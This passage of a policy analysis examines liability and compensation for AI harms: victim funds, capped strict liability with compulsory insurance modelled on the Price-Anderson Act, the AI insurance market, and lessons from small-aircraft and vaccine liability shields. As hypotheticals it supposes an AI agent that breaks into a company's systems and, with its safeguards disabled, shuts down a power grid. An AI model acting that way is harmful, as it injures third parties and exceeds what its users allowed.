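| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies, with riskier ones paying more | Harm that courts cannot reach because it was unforeseeable, or that is too hard to litigate | Grounds for an award | Yes, if they refuse the award |
| Tran (2026) | Insurers, national funds and groups of states, in layers | Cross-border harm to third parties | Harm from an "AI incident", but no fault | Undecided |
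| Logue | Manufacturers and businesses that deploy AI | Physical injuries only | That the injury arose from the use of AI | No |

Totaro and Raso (2025), in *Navigating the future*, expect a federal fund for victims of self-driving cars to be more efficient than litigation. But Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, thinks that supporters of such funds exaggerate the coming wave of lawsuits, and that it gives Congress no good reason to override state tort law.

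### Paying first and recovering the money later

Haykel suggests a compromise that Congress has already tried for oil spills. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. The next year Congress passed a law that made polluters liable for cleanup, damage to property and natural resources, and lost profits. If a polluter cannot or will not pay, victims can claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, and the government then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

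A tax on oil, most recently nine cents a barrel, has supplied most of the fund's income. The rest comes from interest, penalties and the costs it recovers, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act (OPA) Frequently Asked Questions*. The IRS announced in January 2026 that the tax did not apply after 2025. The fund's balance had grown from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill.

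If Congress copied this arrangement for AI, the hacked company could be paid without waiting for a trial. The government would take over the dispute with the developer and, unlike a small business, it can afford experts and years of litigation. The developer would still expect to pay in the end, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

However, the government can recover money only if the developer is legally liable. Oil polluters have few defenses, and a leaking tanker is easy to identify. If an AI fund paid a victim whose case would fail in court, the government's case against the developer would normally fail too, and the fund would bear the loss. A hybrid therefore needs a strong liability rule.

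Compensating victims through liability also requires defendants who can pay. After the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster of 2010, BP and other companies paid about $67 billion directly, so the limit on the federal oil spill fund's spending did not matter. The Congressional Research Service warns that a similar spill by different companies could turn out differently.

### Setting the levy

To set a levy, officials need to know roughly how much harm the fund will have to pay for. Pearl estimates this for self-driving cars. She starts from about 35,000 fatal crashes and 2.4 million injuries a year in the United States, and assumes that full automation prevents 94% of them. She calculates that 1,050 fatal crashes and 72,000 injuries would remain, at a cost of about $2 billion a year. If companies sold 7.4 million of the cars a year, a tax of $270 on each would cover that cost.

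Her arithmetic is wrong. A 94% reduction would leave 2,100 fatal crashes and 144,000 injuries, which would cost nearly $4 billion and require a tax of about $530 a car. That is still affordable, and anyone can correct the figure because the government keeps good records of car crashes.

No comparable records exist for AI agents, whose failures range from bad purchases to hacking. Officials could set the levy too low and exhaust the fund, or too high and discourage useful products. Haykel proposes that the federal government collect reports of AI incidents and start with small pilot funds. One pilot might cover unauthorized transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. This approach should work for frequent, small losses, but it would reveal little about the epidemic case, since even many years of reports might not contain one such event.

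Erdélyi and Erdélyi would collect levies in advance, so that money is ready when victims need it. They concede that companies might then pay too much, because nobody knows how often claims will arise. The alternative is to charge companies after a disaster, when some may already be in financial trouble. They consider a shock large enough to empty an AI fund very unlikely, so they see little need for later charges. That assumption looks much weaker for models that could help cause an epidemic.

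Another problem with voluntary funds is that safe companies may leave. Suppose three developers cause harm that would cost a fund $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year, and each pays a flat levy of $30 million. The safest developer leaves, since it could compensate all its own victims for $10 million. The other two must now pay $40 million each, so the second also leaves, and the most dangerous developer has nobody left to share its costs. Leaving is even more attractive if many victims would lose in court.

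Compulsory membership prevents this, and Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that few of the financial schemes they took as models let companies opt out. Pearl would keep membership voluntary but deny nonmembers the fund's protection from lawsuits. A company would then have a reason to join only if it feared lawsuits more than the levy.

A flat levy also creates moral hazard, and the obvious remedy is experience rating. Rabin and Kenneth Abraham, for example, would eventually base manufacturers' fees on how often their self-driving cars crash, according to Covington's *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). This can work for crashes because they are frequent, but catastrophes are too rare to set fees this way.

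Pearl replies instead that, in return for protection, manufacturers would have to share safety data with the federal road-safety agency and make the improvements it demanded, such as installing a security patch by a deadline. She thinks this could largely or even entirely solve the incentive problem. That seems optimistic, since she also describes the agency as struggling to keep up with the technology.

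Logue's scheme shows that the moral hazard comes from the flat levy, not from dropping the requirement to prove fault. He argues that if each company bears the cost of every physical injury its AI causes, it can have a stronger incentive to prevent injuries than under negligence law.

### Deciding which AI injuries count

Haykel writes that a fund need only verify that harm occurred and that it belongs to a covered category. The hardest work is then defining those categories. The vaccine program can list an injury and how soon after vaccination it must appear. AI systems have no comparable set of typical injuries, and the harm may be a stolen deposit, a ruined reputation or a death.

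Some entries would be easy to write, such as one for purchases that an agent's user did not approve, because the agent's logs should show both the order and the instructions. A fund could pay such claims within days if the developer keeps its logs honestly. But *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* warns that developers can design the records on which their future liability depends, and a fund that relied on those records would be vulnerable in the same way.

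A rule for suicides after heavy use of a chatbot would be much harder to write. Officials would have to choose how many hours of conversation count, and over what period. A popular chatbot has so many users that some will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. A generous rule would pay for many deaths that the chatbot did not cause, and a strict one would send families like the Raines back to proving causation. Fraud is also difficult to cover, because victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI. A fund that paid them without proof of AI use could end up insuring people against fraud in general.

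Most of the proposals avoid these problems by covering less. Pearl leaves out property damage, which she fears would bankrupt the fund, and crashes of partly automated cars, which she thinks drivers are more likely to cause. Logue leaves out financial advice because a market crash can hurt all of an adviser's clients at once and no company could insure against that.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi's broader test may be hard to apply. If a fund covers harm because it was legally unforeseeable, somebody must decide what the developer could have foreseen, which is one of the questions that make trials slow. The answer would also change over time. An agent's first break-in might qualify, but later ones might not, because the first would have put every developer on notice. Their other ground for payment, that a lawsuit would be too costly or complex, is easier to meet but could admit almost any AI claim.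 Tran (2026) expects countries to argue over the definition of an "AI incident" as well.

### The two cases under a fund

Most of these funds would not help the hacked company in the agent case, because it suffered no physical injury and the agent was doing office work outside any sandbox. Suppose Congress created a pure fund that covered break-ins by AI agents. The company would have to show that an agent was responsible and how much it had lost. It could then collect its $20 million, including lost sales if the law covered them. If five developers shared the cost equally through a flat levy, the one whose agent did the damage would pay only $4 million.

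Under the hybrid, the company would receive the same $20 million, and the government would then try to recover all of it from the developer. If the liability rule required negligence and the government could not prove it, the fund would absorb the loss.

In the epidemic case, a pure fund could remove the causation problem that defeats victims' claims in court. Congress could make everyone who fell ill eligible once investigators establish that the criminals used a covered model. Victims would qualify even if the model had raised the criminals' chance of success only from 10% to 15%. But the fund would almost certainly be too small. A fund as large as the oil-spill fund was in 2024 could pay about 19 cents for each dollar of the $50 billion loss. If it also had the oil-spill fund's limit of $1.5 billion per event, it could pay three cents.

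The hybrid would pay victims the same amount at first, but the government would probably recover nothing, because it would have the same trouble proving causation as the victims. The developer might also blame the criminals, using a defense like the one in the oil law that excuses polluters for the acts of certain third parties. Even if Congress removed that defense and made developers pay in proportion to the risk they added, a developer with $10 billion could not pay its share of about $17 billion. Most of the losses would remain with the victims, their insurers, the fund or taxpayers.

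## The case for capped strict liability with compulsory insurance

In the epidemic case, a developer with $10 billion would run out of money after paying about a fifth of the losses, and so would a fund as large as the oil-spill fund. Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, because one accident could do far more damage than a utility could pay for. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on Congress's solution to that problem and proposes a compromise between full liability and a shield. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, without proof of fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance.

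### One liable company and a limit on what it owes

Trout's rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the involvement of biological or nuclear weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The epidemic case would qualify, but the agent case probably would not unless the break-in could easily have caused catastrophic losses, for instance because the hacked company ran part of the power grid.

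After such an event, the developer could still argue that a victim had caused the harm or failed to limit it, but it would lose most other defenses. Victims could sue only the developer, not its customers or suppliers, which helps insurers as well as victims. If victims could sue five companies over one disaster, all five would want insurance, and insurers might have to pay out on several policies at once. With only one company liable, insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk behind a single policy.

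The limit also makes insurance possible, since premiums for an unlimited and very uncertain risk would be prohibitive. Trout thinks a high limit would reduce safety only slightly. A judgment-proof developer already can't pay more than its own assets, so a legal limit well above that, backed by matching insurance, would increase what it can be made to pay. He doubts that a limit much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, and expects it would mostly lead developers to do less.

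Insurance has to be compulsory because the developers that most need it may be the least likely to buy it. The company that gets furthest ahead may well be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. An annual premium would make its executives pay now for a disaster they consider improbable. Compulsory insurance also keeps safer developers in the pool, which is difficult with voluntary funds.

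### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability to the public for an accident and arranges funds for compensation in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), reactor owners must assume all liability for radioactive damage to the public. After a severe release they must also waive most of their legal defenses, which makes their liability close to strict. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant depend on this scheme for compensation.

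The first layer is a $500 million insurance policy for each plant site, the most that insurers will sell. Only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, offers it. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million a site, or 0.3% of the coverage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. With 95 reactors in the scheme, this second layer can provide about $15 billion. If that is not enough, a 5% surcharge raises the maximum per reactor to $165.9 million. The industry's total liability across both layers is capped at about $16.3 billion, including the surcharge.

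Victims might wait years for the full amount. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so the second layer would take nearly seven years to collect. Once payments pass 15% of the money available, a federal court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims.

If damages exceed $16.3 billion, Congress decides whether to provide more compensation. The Act sets out a procedure for considering it, but does not guarantee any or specify where the money would come from.

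No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, where claims and legal costs came to about $71 million of the $140 million the insurers had available. The insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The scheme handled this small disaster well, but it has never had to handle a large one.

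### The same layers in the epidemic case

The nuclear scheme's $16.3 billion would pay victims of the epidemic about 33 cents for each dollar they lost. But nearly all of that money comes from dividing the cost among 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of frontier developers (the table assumes five).

| Who pays | Nuclear scheme as it stands | Five developers at the nuclear rate | Five developers raising the nuclear total |
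|---|---|---|---|
| The liable company's own policy | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The whole industry, afterwards | $15.8 billion (95 × $166 million) | $0.8 billion (5 × $166 million) | $15.8 billion (5 × $3.2 billion) |
| Congress, or else the victims | $33.7 billion | $48.7 billion | $33.7 billion |

An AI scheme would therefore need much larger contributions from each company. Alphabet could afford $3.2 billion to help pay for a rival's disaster, but a young company that is losing money might not be able to.

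Copying the nuclear limit would also weaken the incentive to take care. The $30 million safety measure described earlier pays for itself only if at least $30 billion is at stake, so under a $16.3 billion limit even a company that could pay the full $50 billion would decline it. Under a higher limit backed by insurance, a developer with $10 billion of its own and $20 billion of cover would have just enough at stake to justify the measure, provided the insurer reduces the premium by the full value of the lower risk.

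All this assumes that the victims can prove causation. Trout's scheme removes only the need to prove fault, so the developer's insurer would owe nothing unless the victims showed that the harm probably would not have happened without the model. A statute could presume causation for certain events, as the vaccine injury table does, but insurers would surely charge more for that.

### Why insurers might make developers safer

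Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every accident its customer avoids. The Institute for Law & AI adds that lower risks let insurers charge less and so attract more customers. Insurers can reduce risk in several ways. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and adds a surcharge to the premium based on what they find. Cyber insurers may refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags.

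Insurance can also make things worse. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects failures as well as successes. Some cyber insurers have helped clients hire lawyers who conceal damaging information, which reduces the client's liability but not the danger to anyone else. The nuclear insurance pool insured and inspected the reactor at Three Mile Island, but this did not prevent the meltdown.

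Trout concludes that insurance reduces harm overall only if two conditions hold. First, companies must be taking too little care for reasons that affect the insurer less strongly, such as overconfidence or pressure from competitors. Second, the insurer must find it worthwhile to make them safer. This is most likely when the insurer covers a few large customers against enormous losses, because it cannot afford to wait to learn from accidents. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution seems to do little to reduce it and sometimes increases it, while cover for catastrophic spills and leaks seems to reduce them.

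The second condition also depends on the type of insurer and the liability rule. An insurer with competitors may hesitate to pay for safety improvements, since a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower price. Trout therefore prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). He also prefers strict liability because courts applying negligence tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could lose money by funding research that raised the standard.

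In his analysis, frontier AI meets the first condition. Developers are racing for market share, and safety research is expensive for the company that does it but easy for others to copy. One company's disaster could ruin every developer's reputation, yet each has an incentive to leave precautions to its rivals.

He was surprised to find that a shortage of money was not the main problem. On mid-2025 figures, a $20 billion judgment could have bankrupted several startups but would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This weakens one of his earlier arguments for compulsory insurance and makes the quality of the insurer's inspections more important than the size of the policy.

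The second condition does not hold by default. If lawmakers required many AI companies to buy policies of about $100 million, Trout expects that insurers would compete on price, make little effort to study the risk, and exclude weapons and infrastructure failures wherever the law allowed. He also expects that the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He recommends instead requiring only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each in cover for specified catastrophes, which the insurer could not exclude. These developers could not use their own subsidiaries as insurers, and the insurer would need a high credit rating.

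Insurers he spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, at least 20 times the nuclear rate per dollar of cover. He expects nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. Governments would therefore have to encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if they did not.

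The nuclear industry offers some support for the mutual. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. The institute once got a utility's top executives removed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But operators did not police each other seriously until Three Mile Island, even though Congress had made them share the cost of one another's accidents in 1975. Trout infers that charging operators only after a disaster may not be enough to make them police each other.

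His conclusion calls for some caution. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research. The nuclear institute was also backed by a strong regulator that could revoke licenses. And he acknowledges that insurers find it harder to reduce losses from crime and deliberate misuse, which is how the epidemic case begins. An insurer could check how well a model refuses dangerous requests but could not inspect the criminals who make them.

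### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

Most business policies once made no mention of AI, and in 2025 brokers generally expected them to cover the small losses AI was causing. Insurers have since been adding exclusions. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate policies, according to *The coverage gap*. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

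Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policy interventions to build a robust market for AI insurance. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. In the agent case, if the customer's policy excludes AI, the hacked company has one less source of compensation and more reason to pursue the developer.

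Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI, including startups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and established companies such as Chubb and Munich Re. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* describes setting premiums partly by measuring how well a customer's model performs, the kind of scrutiny Trout hopes for. But when he surveyed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents.

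Developers have little insurance compared with what they could owe. Semafor reported that in 2025 OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity to cover companies that provide models. Insurers particularly fear that one developer's mistake could cause losses for many customers at once.

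Some developers have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money, according to EconoFact. Anthropic had to use some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses that it has promised to compensate others for some losses without limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

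| Cover | Amount | Share of the epidemic's $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks in 2025 | Up to $300 million | 0.6% |
| One nuclear site's own policy | $500 million | 1% |
| The compulsory policy that Trout recommends | $2 billion or more | 4% or more |
| Both layers of the nuclear scheme | $16.3 billion | 33% |
| The most that one company can buy, using several policies | About $20 billion | 40% |

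American property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, so a $50 billion loss would not bankrupt the industry if it were spread widely. But that surplus also has to cover hurricanes, fires and everything else they insure, and few insurers will risk much of it on a danger they can't yet measure.

### The government as the last insurer

Even a well-designed insurance requirement leaves most of the losses from the epidemic uninsured. Trout proposes that the government act openly as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium that reflects how dangerous their work is. The premium would work like a tax on pollution, and the government could spend the money on safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, reactor owners pay nothing for the possibility that Congress will compensate victims above the limit. The premium would be hard to set. Trout suggests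 that prediction markets might help, but says they need considerable work first.

Terrorism insurance offers another model. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover or charged far more for it, and in 2002 Congress created a federal program to support the market. The program requires insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened, and AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends the same exercise for AI. It would cost little, show which insurers were exposed to the same failure, and not require the government to promise anyone money.

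### Is the limit a hidden subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say it protects the nuclear industry from the full cost of its worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to press reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Act would cap liability for a similar three-reactor accident in the United States at $47.8 billion.

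The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely such accidents are. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 a year for each reactor. Suppose an accident at one reactor caused $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion more than the limit, and each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident every year. The subsidy would then be similar to the CBO's estimate, at about $740,000 a year per reactor, or $70 million for the whole industry. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the subsidy would be ten times as large.

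The AI subsidy could be bigger. At a 0.2% yearly chance of the $50 billion epidemic, a $16.3 billion limit would save a developer that could pay the full amount about $67 million a year. It would save nothing for a developer with $10 billion, which could not pay more than that with or without a limit. Trout replies that a limit above the developer's assets does not weaken deterrence. This is right for startups, but the limit would have to be far higher for Alphabet or Microsoft. He also argues that AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums affordable, but that is an argument for subsidizing AI, which Congress could do without taking the money from disaster victims.

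### Can insurers price something that has never happened?

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes. Trout replies that nuclear insurers had the same problem and still estimated risk better than the government did. A 1981 study worked out from their premiums that they expected serious reactor damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the leading government report had estimated once in every 20,000. When researchers later examined the record, the insurers' figure was closer.

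He finds that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they have recognized, even if they lack data, and badly with ones they have not thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns. Before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion. People have at least recognized the danger of AI-assisted epidemics.

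Setting a price for each developer is harder. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could tell careful AI developers from careless ones well enough. Reactors also change slowly, whereas a developer may release several models during a one-year policy. Trout answers that even a crude premium tied to the size of a developer's operations would discourage reckless growth, and that insurers can require particular safeguards without knowing exactly what each is worth. Both points seem right, but a crude premium would not persuade anyone to buy the $30 million safety measure, because the premium would stay the same. The insurer would have to require the measure, much as a regulator would.

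### Would careless customers escape?

Suppose a customer switches off an agent's safeguards, gives it passwords it does not need, and ignores warnings until the agent shuts down a power grid. If only the developer is liable, the customer owes the victims nothing. Trout relies on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that customers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. That is true on average, but it does not address cases like this one, where the customer's recklessness contributes to the harm.

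A statute could deal with such cases by letting the developer's insurer recover money from reckless customers. Victims would still have a single company to sue, and insurers would still need to write only one large policy to cover their claims. The insurer could also require the developer to close the accounts of customers who disable safeguards, which might prevent the accident.

The Price-Anderson Act puts liability for nuclear accidents on the company that runs the reactor rather than the one that designed it. This precedent fits a developer that keeps a model on its own servers, because the developer both designs and runs the model. It fits less well when the developer releases a model for anyone to download, because other people then run it, and neither the developer nor its insurer can monitor them or withdraw the model. Insurers might well refuse to cover such a release, which would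 make it unlawful if insurance were compulsory.

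## Do lawsuits drive useful products off the market?

Proposals to shield AI developers from liability usually assume that lawsuits would otherwise deprive the public of useful products. Makers of small aircraft and vaccines persuaded Congress that this was happening in their industries, and researchers have had decades to test that claim. Output in both industries fell as liability costs rose, but both had other problems at the time. After Congress stepped in, aircraft production recovered only slightly and the number of vaccine makers kept falling.

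### Why small-aircraft sales collapsed

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Sales of piston-engined aircraft, the kind most private pilots fly, fell by a larger proportion, from about 14,000 to 555, according to *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez 2005).

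Lawsuits became much more expensive over roughly the same period. A study for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, found that spending on claims and legal defense grew from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Much of this money was spent defending aircraft that had probably not caused the crash. Beech, one of the three leading makers, studied 203 crashes that federal agencies had investigated over four years. The investigators blamed none of them on design or manufacture, yet claims cost Beech an average of $530,000 each. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, and its chairman later called unlimited exposure to lawsuits the "sole reason". Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

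In 1987 these three companies said that liability cost them between $70,000 and $100,000 for every aircraft they built. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) disputes the arithmetic. Suppose a company has 100,000 aircraft in service, builds 200 new ones this year and pays $20 million for liability insurance. Dividing the premium by this year's production gives $100,000 per aircraft. But the insurance also covers lawsuits over the older aircraft, and dividing by the whole fleet gives about $200. The industry's figure would have risen as production fell, even if lawsuits had stayed the same.

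A manufacturer also can't escape claims over its old aircraft by stopping production. Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits in the eight years it made no piston aircraft. Costs like these can bankrupt a company or deter others from buying it, but they don't make the next aircraft unprofitable. Whether that aircraft is profitable depends on the extra liability it brings, which the industry's figures did not measure.

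Tarry and Truitt attribute much of the collapse to the boom that preceded it. In the late 1970s, dealers bought aircraft hoping that inflation would let them resell at a profit. Flight schools ordered more because veterans were rushing to use subsidized training that they feared would end. Manufacturers mistook this for lasting demand and built too many aircraft. Then fuel prices jumped in 1979, banks' prime lending rate reached 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. People who still wanted a small aircraft could buy one second-hand, since they can last 30 years or more. Production had also halved once before, between an earlier peak of nearly 16,000 aircraft in 1966 and 1970.

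The timing fits this account fairly well. Annual deliveries had already fallen to about 2,500 by 1985, according to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), so roughly nine-tenths of the fall came before Cessna left the market. But liability costs were also rising in those years, so timing alone can't separate the two causes. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits were "not the sole or even the most important cause", although they probably made the slump deeper and longer. They also quote a 1988 letter from the president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which later campaigned for the 1994 law. He called liability a symptom and blamed "unbelievable bad business decisions" by the manufacturers.

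### How far the 1994 law revived the industry

Cessna's chairman announced at the law's White House signing that the company would make piston aircraft again. Ed Bolen, a Senate aide who worked on the law and later ran GAMA, told AIN that nobody had wanted to buy Piper out of bankruptcy because they could not value its old liabilities. Piper later returned under new ownership. By 2000 American shipments had tripled, and one large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

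GAO asked six experts what had caused the recovery in manufacturing, and they rated the law the most important factor. Their ranking deserves some weight, but it is an opinion, and three of the six worked for aviation associations, including GAMA and AOPA. They also credited the strong economy of the 1990s and fractional ownership, in which several companies or individuals buy shares in an aircraft. Elsewhere in the report, GAO says its experts thought fractional ownership had contributed most to general aviation's recent growth.

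Fractional ownership mainly involves business jets, however, so it can't explain why piston shipments rose almost fourfold between 1994 and 2000. Growth in the number of pilots can't explain the rise either, because the number of private pilots fell by 13% between 1994 and 1998. Much of the rise came from Cessna's return, which is the best single piece of evidence that the law brought products back.

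| Year | All small aircraft shipped | Piston-engined aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 18,000 | About 14,000 |
| 1994 | 928 | 555 |
| 2000 | 2,816 | Nearly four times the 1994 figure |
| 2025, worldwide | 3,230 | 1,782 |

The recovery then more or less stopped. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* reports that deliveries rose 2.2% that year, to a total still less than a fifth of the 1978 figure. This comparison understates the fall in American production, because the 2025 figures, unlike the earlier ones, include aircraft made abroad. The industry now earns its money from fewer, more expensive aircraft. GAMA valued the 2025 deliveries at a record $35.7 billion, and Ryan (2026) reports in *Business Jets, Turboprops Lift Q2 GA Shipments* that billings rose again in the first half of 2026 while piston deliveries fell.

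The average price of a new piston aircraft rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, or 25% after inflation. Manufacturers attributed the increase partly to better technology. A simple calculation suggests why the law did little to lower prices. Suppose an aircraft flies for 28 years and its maker expects the same liability costs each year. An 18-year limit removes the last ten years of liability, but those costs are so far in the future that, discounted at 5% a year, they make up only about a fifth of the total when the aircraft is sold. The law gave manufacturers much more relief on aircraft they had already sold, which helped their finances without making new aircraft much cheaper to produce.

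### Vaccine makers before and after 1986

The vaccine industry's crisis was more sudden and affected many more people. The number of lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine rose from 4 in 1980 to 73 in 1984 (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023, *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?*). The average amount claimed per suit more than quadrupled, to $46.5 million. Two companies stopped distributing the vaccine in 1984, and federal health officials advised doctors to postpone booster doses. The vaccine's list price rose from less than 50 cents a dose in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986. Lederle, one of the makers, attributed $8 of the new price to liability.

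By 1986 only two companies made the DTP vaccine, while the polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had one maker each. If one more company had quit, American children could have been left without a vaccine. The legal scholar Edmund Kitch had warned of this in Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) and argued that courts were second-guessing a vaccination policy that almost all medical authorities supported. But the National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that few people had tried to measure the size of the problem.

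*Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?* (Manning 1996) estimates that by 1985 the change in manufacturers' liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized against polio, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough by about a million. When manufacturers are liable, part of a vaccine's price pays to compensate the injured, so parents who buy the vaccine are also buying a kind of compulsory insurance. The higher price would not have deterred them if they had valued that insurance at what it cost, but Manning finds that they valued it at less. The harm is serious if the estimate is right. However, the effect of price is hard to isolate, because a 1982 television documentary about the whooping-cough vaccine both frightened many parents and encouraged lawsuits.

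Lawsuits cannot explain all the departures. There were 26 vaccine manufacturers in 1967, 17 in 1980 and 8 in 1996, according to Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine*. Half of the decline had happened by 1980, before the surge in DTP suits, and the number kept falling under the new law. The article defends the liability shield but acknowledges that regulatory costs and low profits also drove companies away.

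Kim and colleagues compared four childhood vaccines protected by the 1986 law with others between 1980 and 1995. They found that the law raised production of each protected vaccine by about 4 million doses a year, but they found no clear effect on prices. One likely reason is the tax that pays for the compensation fund. From 1988 to 1992 it was $4.56 a dose for DTP, much higher than today, so manufacturers had exchanged much of their liability cost for a tax.

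The estimate may be too low because the comparison group included separate vaccines against measles, mumps and rubella, which the 1986 law also covered. If the law raised production of those vaccines too, comparing the two groups would hide part of its effect.

Shortages did not end either. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors limits on lawsuits, counted eight after 2000. It blamed government price controls and a new wave of suits over the preservative thimerosal, in which plaintiffs tried to get around the law. Duke University research supports the point about prices. Over about a decade, each 10% increase in a vaccine's price was associated with a 1% lower probability of a shortage, according to PharmExec's *Price to Avoid Vaccine Shortages, Say Researchers* (2016). A liability shield does little to prevent shortages when manufacturers earn too little on each dose to keep spare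 capacity.

Supporters of the shield often cite LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine that the FDA approved in 1998, as a useful product lost to a lawsuit. The compensation program did not cover it because the government had not recommended it for routine use. In 1999 a law firm sued on behalf of 121 people who said the vaccine had harmed them, mainly by causing arthritis. An FDA review in 2001 found no proof that the vaccine was dangerous, but the manufacturer withdrew it the next year. The company later settled by paying $1 million in legal fees and nothing to the plaintiffs. However, it gave poor sales as its reason for the withdrawal, and the lack of a routine recommendation would have hurt sales even if nobody had sued.

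### Did the vaccine shield encourage new vaccines?

The best-known evidence that it did comes from Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). She studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 compensation fund, a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. She compared the number of new clinical trials for vaccines against the affected diseases with the number for up to 26 other diseases, from 1983 to 1999.

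The policies were associated with 1.2 to 1.3 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease, over a baseline of about 0.5. New vaccine approvals also rose seven or more years after a policy began. But Finkelstein found no increase in patents or animal tests, which come earlier in development. Companies seem at first to have moved existing projects into trials rather than started new ones.

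Her headline result pools all three policies, so it doesn't show what the liability shield did by itself. Her figures for individual diseases give some indication:

| Vaccines covered by the 1986 fund | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | 0.5 | 0.75 |
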